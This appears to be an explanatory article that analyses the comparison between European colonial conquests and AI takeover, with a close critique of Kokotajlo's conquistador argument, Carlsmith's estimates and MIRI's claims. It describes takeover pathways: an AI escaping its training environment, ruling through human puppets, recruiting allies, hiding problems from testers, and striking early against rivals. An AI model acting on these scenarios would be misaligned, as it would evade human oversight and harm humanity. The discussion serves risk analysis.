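# The comparison between European colonization and AI takeover: its uses and its critics

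## What the comparison says and who has made it

The European-contact analogy compares humanity facing powerful artificial intelligence (AI) with the peoples of the Americas, Australia, India and elsewhere facing European explorers, conquerors and settlers. Writers on AI risk use it to make a loss of human control easier to picture, and some use it to argue that such a loss is likely.

A prominent recent example comes from *Genesis*, the last book of Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) wrote that AI has come to humanity's shores and is, "like the conquistadors, triggering whispers both of excitement and of mistrust". (The conquistadors were the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers who seized territory overseas in the sixteenth century.) Lobo quotes the line in *The Silicon Conquistadors* and adds that AI leaves humanity as vulnerable as the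 Aztecs or the Māori were on the eve of first contact. This is a stronger claim, because people may whisper about a visitor who turns out to be harmless, while vulnerability concerns who would win a conflict.

### Four terms

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, and Fitch begins an interview with him, *Letter from Utopia*, from that definition. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sets a higher bar, superiority to all humans in all domains. The weaker definition is enough here because conquerors do not need to be better at everything. The Spaniards in Mexico were worse than the local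 people at many things, including feeding themselves there.

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. A takeover happens when AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot reverse it. A disaster that people can reverse, such as an AI system seizing a power grid for a weekend, is not a takeover.

People could survive a takeover under that definition. Survivors who live on terms set by AI systems are in custody. Yampolskiy told Fridman that people in this condition would be safe and alive but would not decide anything, "like animals in a zoo".

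### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy runs from a known case, the source, to an unknown one, the target. Here the source case is a conquest and the target case is AI and humanity. A long list of resemblances between them does not make an argument. What matters is a relation: in the source case some feature brought about some outcome, and the target case has that feature too. With the conquest of Mexico as the source, the argument looks something like this:

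1. Between 1519 and 1521 a small Spanish force brought down the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan and rulers of the Aztec Empire.
2. The Spaniards succeeded because they had a certain advantage, A.
3. A superintelligence would have A over humanity.
4. No difference between the two cases would stop A from having the same effect.
5. Therefore a superintelligence could bring down human rule.

Short uses of the analogy tend to state premise 1 and leave the reader to fill in the rest, although the conclusion depends mostly on premises 2 and 4. Premise 2 is a causal claim about the sixteenth century, and historians disagree about what A was. Some would object to premise 1 as well. Publishers Weekly's review of *Conquistadors and Aztecs*, by the historian Stefan Rinke, credits him with replacing the tale of a small band that beat an empire through better technology and tactics with a much more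 complex series of events. The evidence for even the most famous scene, the first meeting of Montezuma and Cortés, is thin. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, nearly everything known about that meeting comes from the foot soldier Bernal Díaz, whose account Restall distrusts. The historical case is therefore only partly known, and an error about Mexico will carry over into the conclusion about AI.

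Disanalogies are relevant to premise 4. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. The conquistadors rode horses and AI systems do not, but this is a disanalogy only if horses were a large part of A. Not every disanalogy weakens the argument. If Hernán Cortés, the leader of the Spanish expedition, won with a modest advantage, then an opponent with a much bigger advantage of the same kind should find the task easier. The advantage must be of the same kind because a huge lead in mathematics cannot replace steel or immunity to smallpox unless it can produce an equivalent.

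In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the standard way of keeping track of how two things compare. She sorted their features into known likenesses, known differences and points still open, which she called the positive, negative and neutral analogy. Her example compared gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide, but only the balls have colours. The neutral analogy covers the properties of the balls that physicists have not yet found in molecules or ruled out, and the comparison's predictions come from these open points.

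Hesse also required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source case, to the feature the argument projects onto the other case. A 1785 argument by the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid shows why. Reid observed that the planets, like the Earth, circle the Sun, get their light from it and are subject to gravity, and thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they too have inhabitants. These similarities are real, but they don't include the air and water that life on Earth depends on, and adding more of the same sort, such as moons, would not have strengthened the argument.

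Hesse's sorting of likenesses, differences and open questions can be used to test an argument based on the European-contact analogy, by checking which of these points its conclusion depends on. One likeness is that the newcomer has methods the hosts cannot foresee. An obvious difference is that people build and train AI systems and own the buildings where they run, whereas the Aztecs did not create the Spaniards. It is an open question whether a superintelligence would want anything that humans have, or would find human allies as Cortés found Indigenous ones.

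### Illustration and evidence

Someone who cites a conquest may be trying to show that something similar is possible or that it is probable. Showing that it is possible takes much less evidence, because a single clear case refutes the claim that such things never happen.

Foyle, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a dialogue in which a speaker on AI risk uses the comparison as an illustration. People on a shore are watching a strange ship. One reasons that a ship holds only so many men and that the local warriors are strong. Another replies that nobody on shore could have built that ship, so its crew may have better weapons too, perhaps "magic sticks" that make a noise, after which you fall over. The objector asks where this idea came from, since nobody present knows how to make such a stick. The speaker then retells the story without the colonial setting, using people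 of 1825 who are waiting for a portal to open onto 2025. Both versions show that failing to imagine how a stronger party would win is a poor reason to think that it can't. The dialogue doesn't help readers estimate how often a strange ship carries enemies, or how often the enemies win.

Evidence has to change a probability, and it takes a little arithmetic to see how a sixteenth-century event could do that for a twenty-first-century one. Let G be a general claim, that a large enough advantage in skill and tools lets a small group overpower a large society. Let T be a takeover, supposing that someone has built a misaligned superintelligence. Then

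P(T) = P(T | G) × P(G) + P(T | not G) × P(not G).

If the conquests are evidence about T only through G, they can change P(T) only by changing P(G). In an invented example, a reader gives a takeover a probability of 0.5 if G is true and 0.1 if it is false. The reader starts with P(G) at 0.3, so P(T) is 0.22. After reading about Mexico and Peru, the reader raises P(G) to 0.6, and P(T) rises to 0.34. The change is real but smaller than a reader might expect from such dramatic stories.

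The formula also shows two ways to dispute the argument. A critic may hold that AI differs so much from an invading army that G has no bearing on it. In that case P(T | G) equals P(T | not G), and historical evidence about G cannot change P(T). Or the critic may accept that G matters but object to the sample, because a writer who collects only the expeditions that succeeded will overestimate P(G). Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, landed in Florida in 1528 with about three hundred men, of whom four are known to have survived.

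### Three claims

The uses of the analogy sort into three claims:

1. A small force can overpower a large society.
2. A stronger newcomer has reasons to take what the weaker side holds.
3. Life under the victor can be bad even where people survive.

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque gives the fullest defence of the claim about small forces. That claim is only about power. Even if it is entirely right, AI could still be harmless, because a system able to overpower humanity might have no reason to do so.

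The claim about taking has to supply a cause. Europeans wanted gold, land, labour and converts. An AI system has no obvious reason to want converts, so the claim needs a motive that does not depend on human appetites. One candidate is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would still seek resources, security and freedom from interference. Yampolskiy gave a deliberately speculative example on Triggernometry, a British interview show, in 2026. A superintelligence might chill the whole planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, and everyone would freeze as a side effect, without any greed or hatred on its part. He conceded that such hypotheticals "are not grounded in anything".

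The claim about life under the victor could hold even without a battle. People could gradually come under AI control by handing over one decision after another, with no AI counterpart to Cortés. The claim still requires an explanation of why the terms of life under AI would be bad. Conquest provides many examples of bad terms, but their causes, such as settlers' demand for land, may or may not have a parallel in AI.

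### Who has made the comparison

The best-known version of the comparison is about extraterrestrials rather than AI. In a 2010 television documentary, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned against contact with aliens and compared a visit from them to the arrival of Columbus, which "didn't turn out well for the Native Americans", as Heussner (2010) reported in *Stephen Hawking* for ABC News. In a passage that appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *If aliens call, should we answer?*, he imagined them living in massive ships, "having used up all the resources from their home planet", and looking for other planets to colonize. This is the claim about taking, with scarcity as the motive. Hawking used the Columbus line again in a second documentary in 2016, as National Geographic (2018) recalled after his death.

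By then Hawking had begun to speak of AI in similar terms. In the spring of 2014 he wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for the British newspaper *The Independent* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They asked whether humanity, if a superior alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here". They thought this was more or less what was happening with AI, since few researchers outside a few non-profit institutes were seriously studying the dangers. Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014) fairly described the article as a call for more such research. The article does not mention Columbus or conquest, though it does imagine a technology "out-manipulating human leaders" and developing weapons beyond human understanding, which comes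 near the claim about small forces. But the alien message itself supports only the advice to prepare, which requires only that the visitors might be dangerous.

In *Intelligent Machines*, an essay for the website Edge, the astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) set Hawking's remark about aliens beside his statement that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Livio observed that the two warnings, taken seriously, could imply that people should neither look for advanced civilizations nor try to build superior machines. The alien version hides the fact that humanity decides whether to build the machines, since it has no say in whether aliens exist.

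*Genesis* makes the colonial comparison explicit and casts AI itself as the newcomer. The book, by Henry Kissinger and the technologists Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, came out in November 2024, nearly a year after Kissinger's death. Its line about the conquistadors appears in a chapter on politics, and the intended lesson is hard to determine. *Book review*, a review of *Genesis* on LessWrong, takes the lesson to be that humanity is about as ready for AI as the Aztecs were for the Spaniards. The same review finds the book "frustratingly abstract and vague" about the risks. survival8's *Politics (Ch.4)* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the chapter, dwells on how Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, hesitated, and how Cortés then governed through him as a captive. On that reading, the danger is less a military defeat than AI making the decisions behind a government that still appears to be run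 by humans. This idea is more interesting, but an unsigned summary is weak evidence of what the three authors meant. Schmidt, at least, was thinking about AI keeping humans under its control when the book appeared. Axios (2024) reported him saying that humanity could become "the dog" to AI's human.

Lobo, a lawyer and ethicist, makes the most deliberate use of colonial history, mostly to support the claim about life under the victor. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct, so that a more intelligent system would want people to thrive. Lobo responds with the example of boarding schools in Canada and Australia, which took in Indigenous children to replace their culture with a Western education. There, a stronger party professed to care for a weaker one and did it great harm. The example is a good argument against assuming that good intentions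 are enough, but it is less useful as a forecast, because the schools belonged to states that wanted Indigenous land and had decided that Indigenous cultures should disappear. Nobody has shown that an AI with Hinton's instinct would have similar aims. Lobo also cites the Chinese, who at first tolerated the odd Western sailors they called "Red Hairs" and whose descendants suffered at the hands of those sailors' successors. In that case, people misjudged newcomers who looked unimpressive, and the events unfolded over centuries.

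Yampolskiy is a less clear-cut member of the group. Readers credit him with a version of the analogy in which humanity faces AI as people with sticks faced people with guns, but his reasoning in recent interviews is more general. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he argued that people have never managed to make one another safe: employees steal data and spouses cheat. In his view, society copes because all humans have roughly equal power and intelligence, so many can control one. Something "a million times smarter" would end that equality.

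On this argument the conquest of Mexico makes a poor source case, because Spaniards and Mexica were equally intelligent, and the Mexica once drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. This may be why Yampolskiy, as he told Triggernometry, frequently uses a comparison between squirrels and humans instead. Squirrels have no concept of a gun or a trap, so they could not foresee how people would kill them. This comparison belongs with the second-species argument, which holds that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. The squirrels face the right sort of gap in intelligence, but they have no governments to capture and no rivals to recruit as allies. The Mexica had both, but their opponents were no more intelligent than they were. When an interviewer suggested that people might live as an AI's well-kept pets, Yampolskiy answered that owners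 sometimes neuter pets or put them to sleep, and that this was still "one of the better outcomes".

All of these writers compare AI systems to the European colonizers. Others compare the companies that build AI systems to the colonizers, which leads to a different moral.

### The conquests in question

Nearly all the historical material comes from a handful of events. Their lengths alone are a reason not to treat conquest as one kind of thing, since the fall of Tenochtitlan took about two years and the conquest of Peru took forty.

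- Mexico, 1519 to 1521. Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in the spring of 1519 and met Moctezuma in Tenochtitlan on 8 November. The city fell in August 1521 to the Spaniards and a far larger number of Indigenous allies.
- Peru, 1532 to 1572. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532. An independent Inca state held out at Vilcabamba until 1572.
- The Indian Ocean, 1506 to 1513. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque left Lisbon in 1506, attacked Hormuz in 1507, took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and failed to take Aden in 1513.
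- Australia, from 1788. A British fleet carrying convicts reached Sydney Cove in January 1788, and settlement spread from there without any treaty that the Crown recognized.
- New Zealand, 1840. Representatives of the British Crown and a number of Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi on 6 February, and more chiefs signed in the following months. The English and Māori texts differ on how much authority the chiefs gave up, and war broke out in the north within five years.

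## The claim that a small force can take over a large society

The usual reference for this claim is Kokotajlo (2020), *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a blog post published on 29 February 2020 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Kokotajlo argued that small forces have occasionally conquered large parts of the world within a few years with only a modest lead over their opponents. He thought a takeover by a small AI was therefore less implausible than people tend to assume. He had read Wikipedia articles but no history books, and he told readers that he was not a historian and that his cases did not prove anything about AI. He has since worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. Rodriguez, who interviewed him in 2025, says his narrative forecast *AI 2027* describes a rapid path to superintelligence that could end in a takeover by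 misaligned AI.

### The view he was answering

He later explained that he had been arguing against a view he had heard from several people, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his paraphrase, which they might not accept word for word, a single actor can take over the world only if it has more power than everyone else combined. It must therefore start out enormous, like the United States or China, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. A new AI system in a laboratory is not enormous, but it could outgrow everyone else if AI began to improve itself in only one place. People who held this view expected such progress to happen in many places at once.

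He also called a related view the China Argument. On this view, China is far more capable than the most capable human and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than any human to do so.

In both arguments, a takeover is a single contest between the newcomer and everyone else. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo instead described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you. You do this partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by being a better Schelling point than they are. A Schelling point is the option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. You can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next fight.

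Suppose a force only fights opponents as strong as it currently is, and after each win it recruits 80 per cent of the beaten side's strength. Each victory multiplies its strength by 1.8, so after twelve victories it is more than a thousand times as strong as when it started. The force doesn't need to start out stronger than all its opponents combined, but it has to fight them one at a time, because it would lose its first battle if they united at the start. It also needs a long run of wins. If it has a 90 per cent chance of winning each fight, its chance of winning all twelve is about 28 per cent.

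### Three conquests

In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons to attack an empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples on his route and allied with others. In Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000, he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. The expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own, commanded by Narváez, soon landed to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men with the emperor, marched to the coast, defeated the new force and took the survivors into his army. By the time he returned to the city, its people were turning on his men, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. He came back for the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000.

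Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was larger than the Aztec one and was in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro got close to the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. He gave orders through the emperor for months before killing him, and the Spaniards then ruled through puppets. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion. The rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

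Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. He also had a narrower aim, which was to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out of its trade. His opponents had technology close to his own, and in several battles they had more cannons. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, which makes him important to the argument, because critics can attribute the two American conquests largely to disease. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513. That overstates his success, because he failed that year to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, one of the old spice routes to the Mediterranean.

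In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo said that on paper he would have expected the conquistadors to handle a force ten times their size, but that they defeated empires "four orders of magnitude bigger than them". That ratio compares an expedition with a whole population. At the siege of Tenochtitlan in Mexico, the two armies may have been about equal in size, and Spaniards made up around one per cent of Cortés's army. "Small force" fairly describes the expedition Cortés began with and the group that ended up in charge, but not the army that took the city.

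### The four lessons

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly even though it has

- only a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power,
- technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', but not by much,
- very little information about the place when it starts,
- and serious quarrels in its own ranks.

He gives each of these a counterpart in AI. On resources, he suggests picturing a war between human factions rather than between humans and robots. A faction with AI advisers might defeat one without them, and by the end the advisers might be the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to suppress the rest. On technology, he thinks an AI might not need new machines, because better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence work and propaganda could be enough. The AI's lead could also be over other AIs. In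 a world full of AI systems that people mostly control, one that is somewhat better than the rest might still escape human control.

Cortés knew little about Mexico beyond rumours of a rich empire, but two years later he ruled it. Kokotajlo compares him with an AI that has worked out that it is in a training environment and hacked its way out, but knows only a few general facts about its makers. He says that if the AI learns fast, its initial ignorance may not protect anyone.

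The point about quarrels is the hardest to explain, and Kokotajlo admits that it astonishes him. Pizarro and his fellow conquistadors fought a civil war before they had finished conquering Peru, yet no local ruler managed to split the Spaniards into factions and come out on top. Kokotajlo thinks cunning was part of the reason but that it was "mostly other things", and he guesses that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered. He also expects AI systems to coordinate well enough to conquer the world even while competing fiercely. The conquests give little support to that expectation, since he has not identified what held the Spaniards together.

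He anticipates the charge of cherry-picking, that three conquerors chosen from all of history might simply be the luckiest or the most gifted. He replies that his three came from one small region within one generation and attacked three separate parts of the world, and that dozens of lesser conquerors followed them. He also sees few failures to set against them, because the Americas had no other empires of that size and there was only one Indian Ocean. He had not heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began writing, but he predicted from the first two cases that a third would exist and went looking for it.

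This is good evidence against the suggestion that it was all luck, since Iberian adventurers of that period plainly had some advantage. It is weaker evidence of how often such an advantage was enough, because Kokotajlo was looking for a success and found one. When someone asked about failed conquistadors after the talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or met a similar end. He added that this very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

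Whether those parties count depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. Laplace's rule for small samples estimates the chance of success by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then dividing the first by the second. Three successes in three attempts give an estimate of 80 per cent for the next attempt. Adding ten starved expeditions as failures lowers it to about 27 per cent. Kokotajlo could reasonably reply that a party that never found an empire never tried to conquer one, so it shouldn't count as a failure. But an AI might also run out of the resources it needed before it reached anything worth taking.

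### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs:

1. In the early sixteenth century three small forces each took control of a much larger society or region within a few years.
2. They had few resources, a modest lead in technology and cunning, little information, and quarrels among themselves.
3. So a small force with a modest lead can sometimes take over a large society quickly.
4. An AI system, or a small group of them, could have at least as great a lead over humanity in the respects that mattered.
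5. The modern world is not much harder to take over, in those respects, than the societies those forces attacked.
6. So AI systems could take over without overwhelming technology and without most of the world's power.

If the first two premises are true, step 3 follows. This weakens the view that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined, at least for large regions.

The argument depends on step 5, which Kokotajlo does not state. The conquistadors took regions, and nobody has ever taken the whole world. In the discussion after the talk, one participant asked why there had never been a world empire if each conquest makes the next one easier. Someone replied that communication and loyalty get harder to maintain as an empire spreads. An AI that can copy itself and send messages instantly might have less trouble with both. But its opponents also have fast communications,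 and the rest of the world would hear about a seized capital within minutes.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a coup, rather than a conquest, as a precedent for a sudden loss of control. On 11 September 1973, the Chilean military overthrew Salvador Allende's government and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The coup illustrates how quickly an established order can fall and how hard it can be to restore, but it doesn't support step 3, because the military was not a small force.

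Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that such a takeover could happen. Kokotajlo concludes that such conquests are "occasionally possible" and that a small AI taking over in mildly favourable circumstances "isn't as implausible" as some think, but he gives no probability. A reader who had put the chance of such a takeover at zero should raise it, though the post may give no reason to change an estimate of 20 per cent.

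### From experience to intelligence

Step 4 depends on what kind of lead the conquistadors had. Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of it. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He proposes that the conquistadors also had strategic and diplomatic cunning learned from experience, since one small region is unlikely to have produced so many born commanders at once. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent about a century building forts and seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro had the example of Cortés.

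He then did what few users of historical analogies do and wrote down his predictions, with probabilities, before reading further, under the title *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He marked his own answers afterwards and did well on Peru. He had been 90 per cent confident that Pizarro learned from Cortés, and Pizarro had in fact interviewed Cortés. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro through their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush and kept obeying their emperor after his capture.

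The evidence from Mexico was less clear. He judged that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in military knowledge, since they had not met cavalry or fought at night, but that their information about Cortés's movements was "extremely good" from the moment he arrived in their territory. He had expected, with 65 per cent confidence, to find that they were worse at diplomacy, but he concluded that the answer was "unclear". The factor he had added to explain all three conquests therefore has strong support in one of them and doubtful support in Mexico, the most famous. He also checked his predictions against a nineteenth-century narrative by William Prescott, and historians have been trying to get away from Prescott for some time, as the title of one review essay, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, shows.

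But no AI has experience of taking over a world. Kokotajlo addresses this difficulty in a parenthesis, suggesting that an advantage in intelligence might bring the same benefits as one in experience.

Experience helped Pizarro because it let him predict what an emperor's subjects would do once he held the emperor, and a better reasoner needs fewer examples to make a good prediction. An AI trained on a large part of what people have written would also have accounts of Cortés in its training data, but its opponents have read about him too. Pizarro's advantage in Peru was that he had heard about Mexico and the Incas had not, and an AI can't get that kind of exclusive knowledge from reading.

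Humans can also gain experience of AI by putting the same system through the same test a thousand times, which no Inca general could do with Pizarro. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, gave a reason to doubt how much this helps. He said that AI systems can already tell when someone is testing them, and that a superintelligence would not let humanity notice a problem until it was too late to solve it. If he is right, people would learn from the tests only how the system behaves when tested, and they would have less warning than the Mexica, who could watch Cortés coming.

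Kokotajlo himself later raised the case of Japan, though he did not want to rely on it heavily. When an American fleet came in the 1850s to force Japan to open to trade, the Japanese government was behind in technology but not in information, because the Dutch had warned it. Japan kept its independence and modernized. He thought that greater unity in Japan, or less greed on the American side, might explain more of the outcome than the warning did. Still, if knowledge of the visitor can make up for inferior weapons, then humanity's position depends partly on how well it understands AI before any conflict, and on whether a warning can also make up for a gap in intelligence.

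He also argues that if he is wrong about cunning, and the conquistadors had no such advantage, then "the conclusion is even stronger", because they won with less. This holds only if nothing else replaces cunning in the explanation. If disease or luck explains their victories instead, the conquerors had a great deal of help that an AI may not get. Critics raised disease soon after publication, and he added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three history books, he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct.

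### The later review and the 40 per cent

In late 2021 he reviewed his own post and stood by it. He wrote that he had been trying to correct a belief he had encountered among people he respected, including staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. They seemed to think that to take over, an AI would need god-like powers, greater than those of the rest of the world combined. As evidence that the point mattered, he cited a report written at Open Philanthropy that gave "a mere 40% credence" to takeover even if an AI had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage.

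The report is an argument in six premises. The 40 per cent belongs to the fifth, which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, words as the claim that some AI power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity by 2070. The figure assumes that the four earlier premises are true:

1. It has become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over people would do for them.
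2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.

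These conditions do not mention an escape, and the damage could come from many systems in many places, so the review's summary is a little more dramatic than the original. Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity is also far lower than the 40 per cent figure. His estimate for the whole chain, ending in existential catastrophe, was about 5 per cent in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. It is easy to drop the conditions when restating the premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents the same premises as unconditional claims, and notes the change openly.

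Carlsmith's total is a product of conditional probabilities, so it rises in proportion to each of them. If the example of the conquistadors persuaded him to raise his probability for this premise from 40 to 80 per cent, and nothing else changed, his original total of 5 per cent would become 10. Certainty would bring it to 12.5. Either increase would be large for an estimate of this kind, but most of his doubt in 2021 lay in the other premises.

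The remaining 60 per cent could come from the prospect that people would correct the problem, rather than from a belief that takeover requires god-like powers. Carlsmith's chapter on correction discusses warning shots, competition for power and feedback loops through which people fix what has gone wrong. A trillion dollars of damage would be a clear warning, and a reader can accept everything Kokotajlo says about small forces and still expect governments to react in time. The Mexica did react to Cortés and drove him out of their capital in 1520, but he was able to return the next year because another city had taken him in.

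### Weapons that nobody imagined

Another version of the argument assumes a large lead instead of a modest one. The weaker side loses to weapons it could not have imagined, like the noisy sticks in the dialogue about the strange ship. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, made the argument in general terms in another episode of Clearer Thinking. He said that a system as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies that are hard to imagine now, and would in principle probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor in the world. The host, Spencer Greenberg, compared this to guns against swords, where the side with swords "is always going to lose".

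The conquest of Mexico fits this version poorly. According to Kokotajlo, the conquistadors fought mostly with swords, and their guns took two minutes to reload. Many of them swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and they were nearly wiped out several times. Historians disagree about how far behind the Aztecs were in weapons, but nobody thinks the Spaniards had a lead close to the one Bourgon has in mind.

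Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and president, defend a version of the claim that does not depend on historical evidence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the chapter on how humanity would fare in a conflict with AI is titled "We'd Lose". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the objections that the chapter addresses, including the objection that it imagines impossible science-fiction technology. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can be sure that Stockfish will beat a human without knowing which moves it will play, and they argue that one can likewise be sure a superintelligence would win without knowing its strategy or what strange technologies it would invent.

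The comparison explains well why a person can predict an outcome without predicting the route to it. But Stockfish starts every game with the same pieces as its opponent. An AI in one data centre, facing governments with armies and power stations, starts several pieces down, and even a very strong player loses if it starts with too few pieces. So the example doesn't show how much superior skill is worth when the other side has nearly all the resources, which is the question Kokotajlo was trying to answer from history.

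According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in the book that an AI wouldn't need an enormous lead, and that one about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster and work around the clock. In his *Book review* of the book, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that AI systems will probably invent things nobody is considering, and adds that a superintelligence would win even without such inventions. He also points to the hard steps in the book's fictional scenario: the copies of the AI have to work together, the AI has to get well ahead of its rivals, and humans have to fail to mount a coordinated response. Two of these steps, unity among the attackers and division among the defenders, are familiar from the conquests of Mexico and Peru.

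Other writers keep the two arguments apart. In the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky calls the argument from superintelligence and advanced technology the "standard" one, then considers what would happen if AI systems with merely human-like research and planning abilities worked together against humanity. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a scenario in which a few misaligned systems quickly invent and deploy technologies far more powerful than anything people have. It cites Jared Diamond for the precedent that innovation has often given some groups overwhelming advantages. It also notes that many researchers worry more about gradually losing control to millions or billions of AI copies, a process that doesn't much resemble an invading army.

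If Kokotajlo is right that a small lead is enough, danger could begin with systems only somewhat better than people at strategy and persuasion, well before anyone builds a superintelligence. If takeover needs weapons that no one has imagined, the world probably has longer and might see the advantage building up. The small-lead claim is harder to establish, since a person can be quite sure that machine guns beat spears and still doubt that 500 men with slightly better swords can take an empire. It is also the stronger claim, because it implies that bigger leads of the same kind would be enough, while the unknown-weapons claim does not imply that smaller ones would be.

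### Miller's precedents and the problem of rivals

The economist James Miller has extended the argument in two ways. One is a long catalogue, written with extensive help from AI, that matches thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with cases from history and nature. He lists Kokotajlo's three conquests under unequal power, along with many other cases, including the colonization of Australia, the East India Company and the Scramble for Africa.

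These additions do not all support the same claim. In Australia, as Miller describes it, a stronger society met small and dispersed communities, which has little to do with a small force beating a large one. The East India Company fits better. It began as a trading firm, then acquired an army, the right to collect taxes and eventually a state, through alliances and subsidies as well as battles. Miller takes it as a template for AI systems that people bring in to manage logistics or finance and that end up governing. The Company shows how a takeover could proceed without anyone ever deciding to hand over power.

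In the Scramble for Africa, European states divided a continent by negotiating with one another and paid little attention to the people who lived there. Miller compares a misaligned superintelligence to those states. The case is also evidence against the hope that competing AI systems would protect humanity by keeping each other in check, because the European powers were rivals and Africans lost their land anyway. But these were the strongest states in the world, so again the force was not small. Miller's catalogue also has the fault that Kokotajlo tried to guard against, because it collects cases in which the stronger party won and leaves out ones like Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent.

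Miller's other contribution, a post from early 2024, presents rivalry among conquerors as a reason to strike early. Cortés could not safely wait until he was sure of winning, because a governor was trying to arrest him and other Spaniards wanted the same prize. Kokotajlo, by contrast, treats the conquistadors' disunity as a handicap that they somehow overcame.

To apply this reasoning to AI, suppose a system has a 40 per cent chance of taking over if it acts now and a 90 per cent chance if it waits a year. With no rivals, it should wait. But if there is a chance q that a rival moves first and shuts it out, its chance of success if it waits is 0.9 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.4 once q passes about 56 per cent. The rival could be another company's system or the model that the system's own developer plans to replace it with. Competition would then lead to earlier attempts with lower odds of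 success. Many of those would fail, so people might get warnings that they would never get from an AI that had no rivals and could wait.

Rivals can make deals, contrary to the argument's assumption. The governments that carved up Africa were rivals, and they found it easier to agree on borders than to fight each other over every territory.

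## Whether disease, weapons or skill explains the conquests

Kokotajlo's three conquests are relevant to AI only if the conquistadors won by means that an AI might also have, such as better strategy or technology. If Cortés and Pizarro won because of smallpox, Mexico and Peru are poor evidence of what a lead in strategy or technology can do, even though both men had small forces.

### Barnett's objection and the first replies

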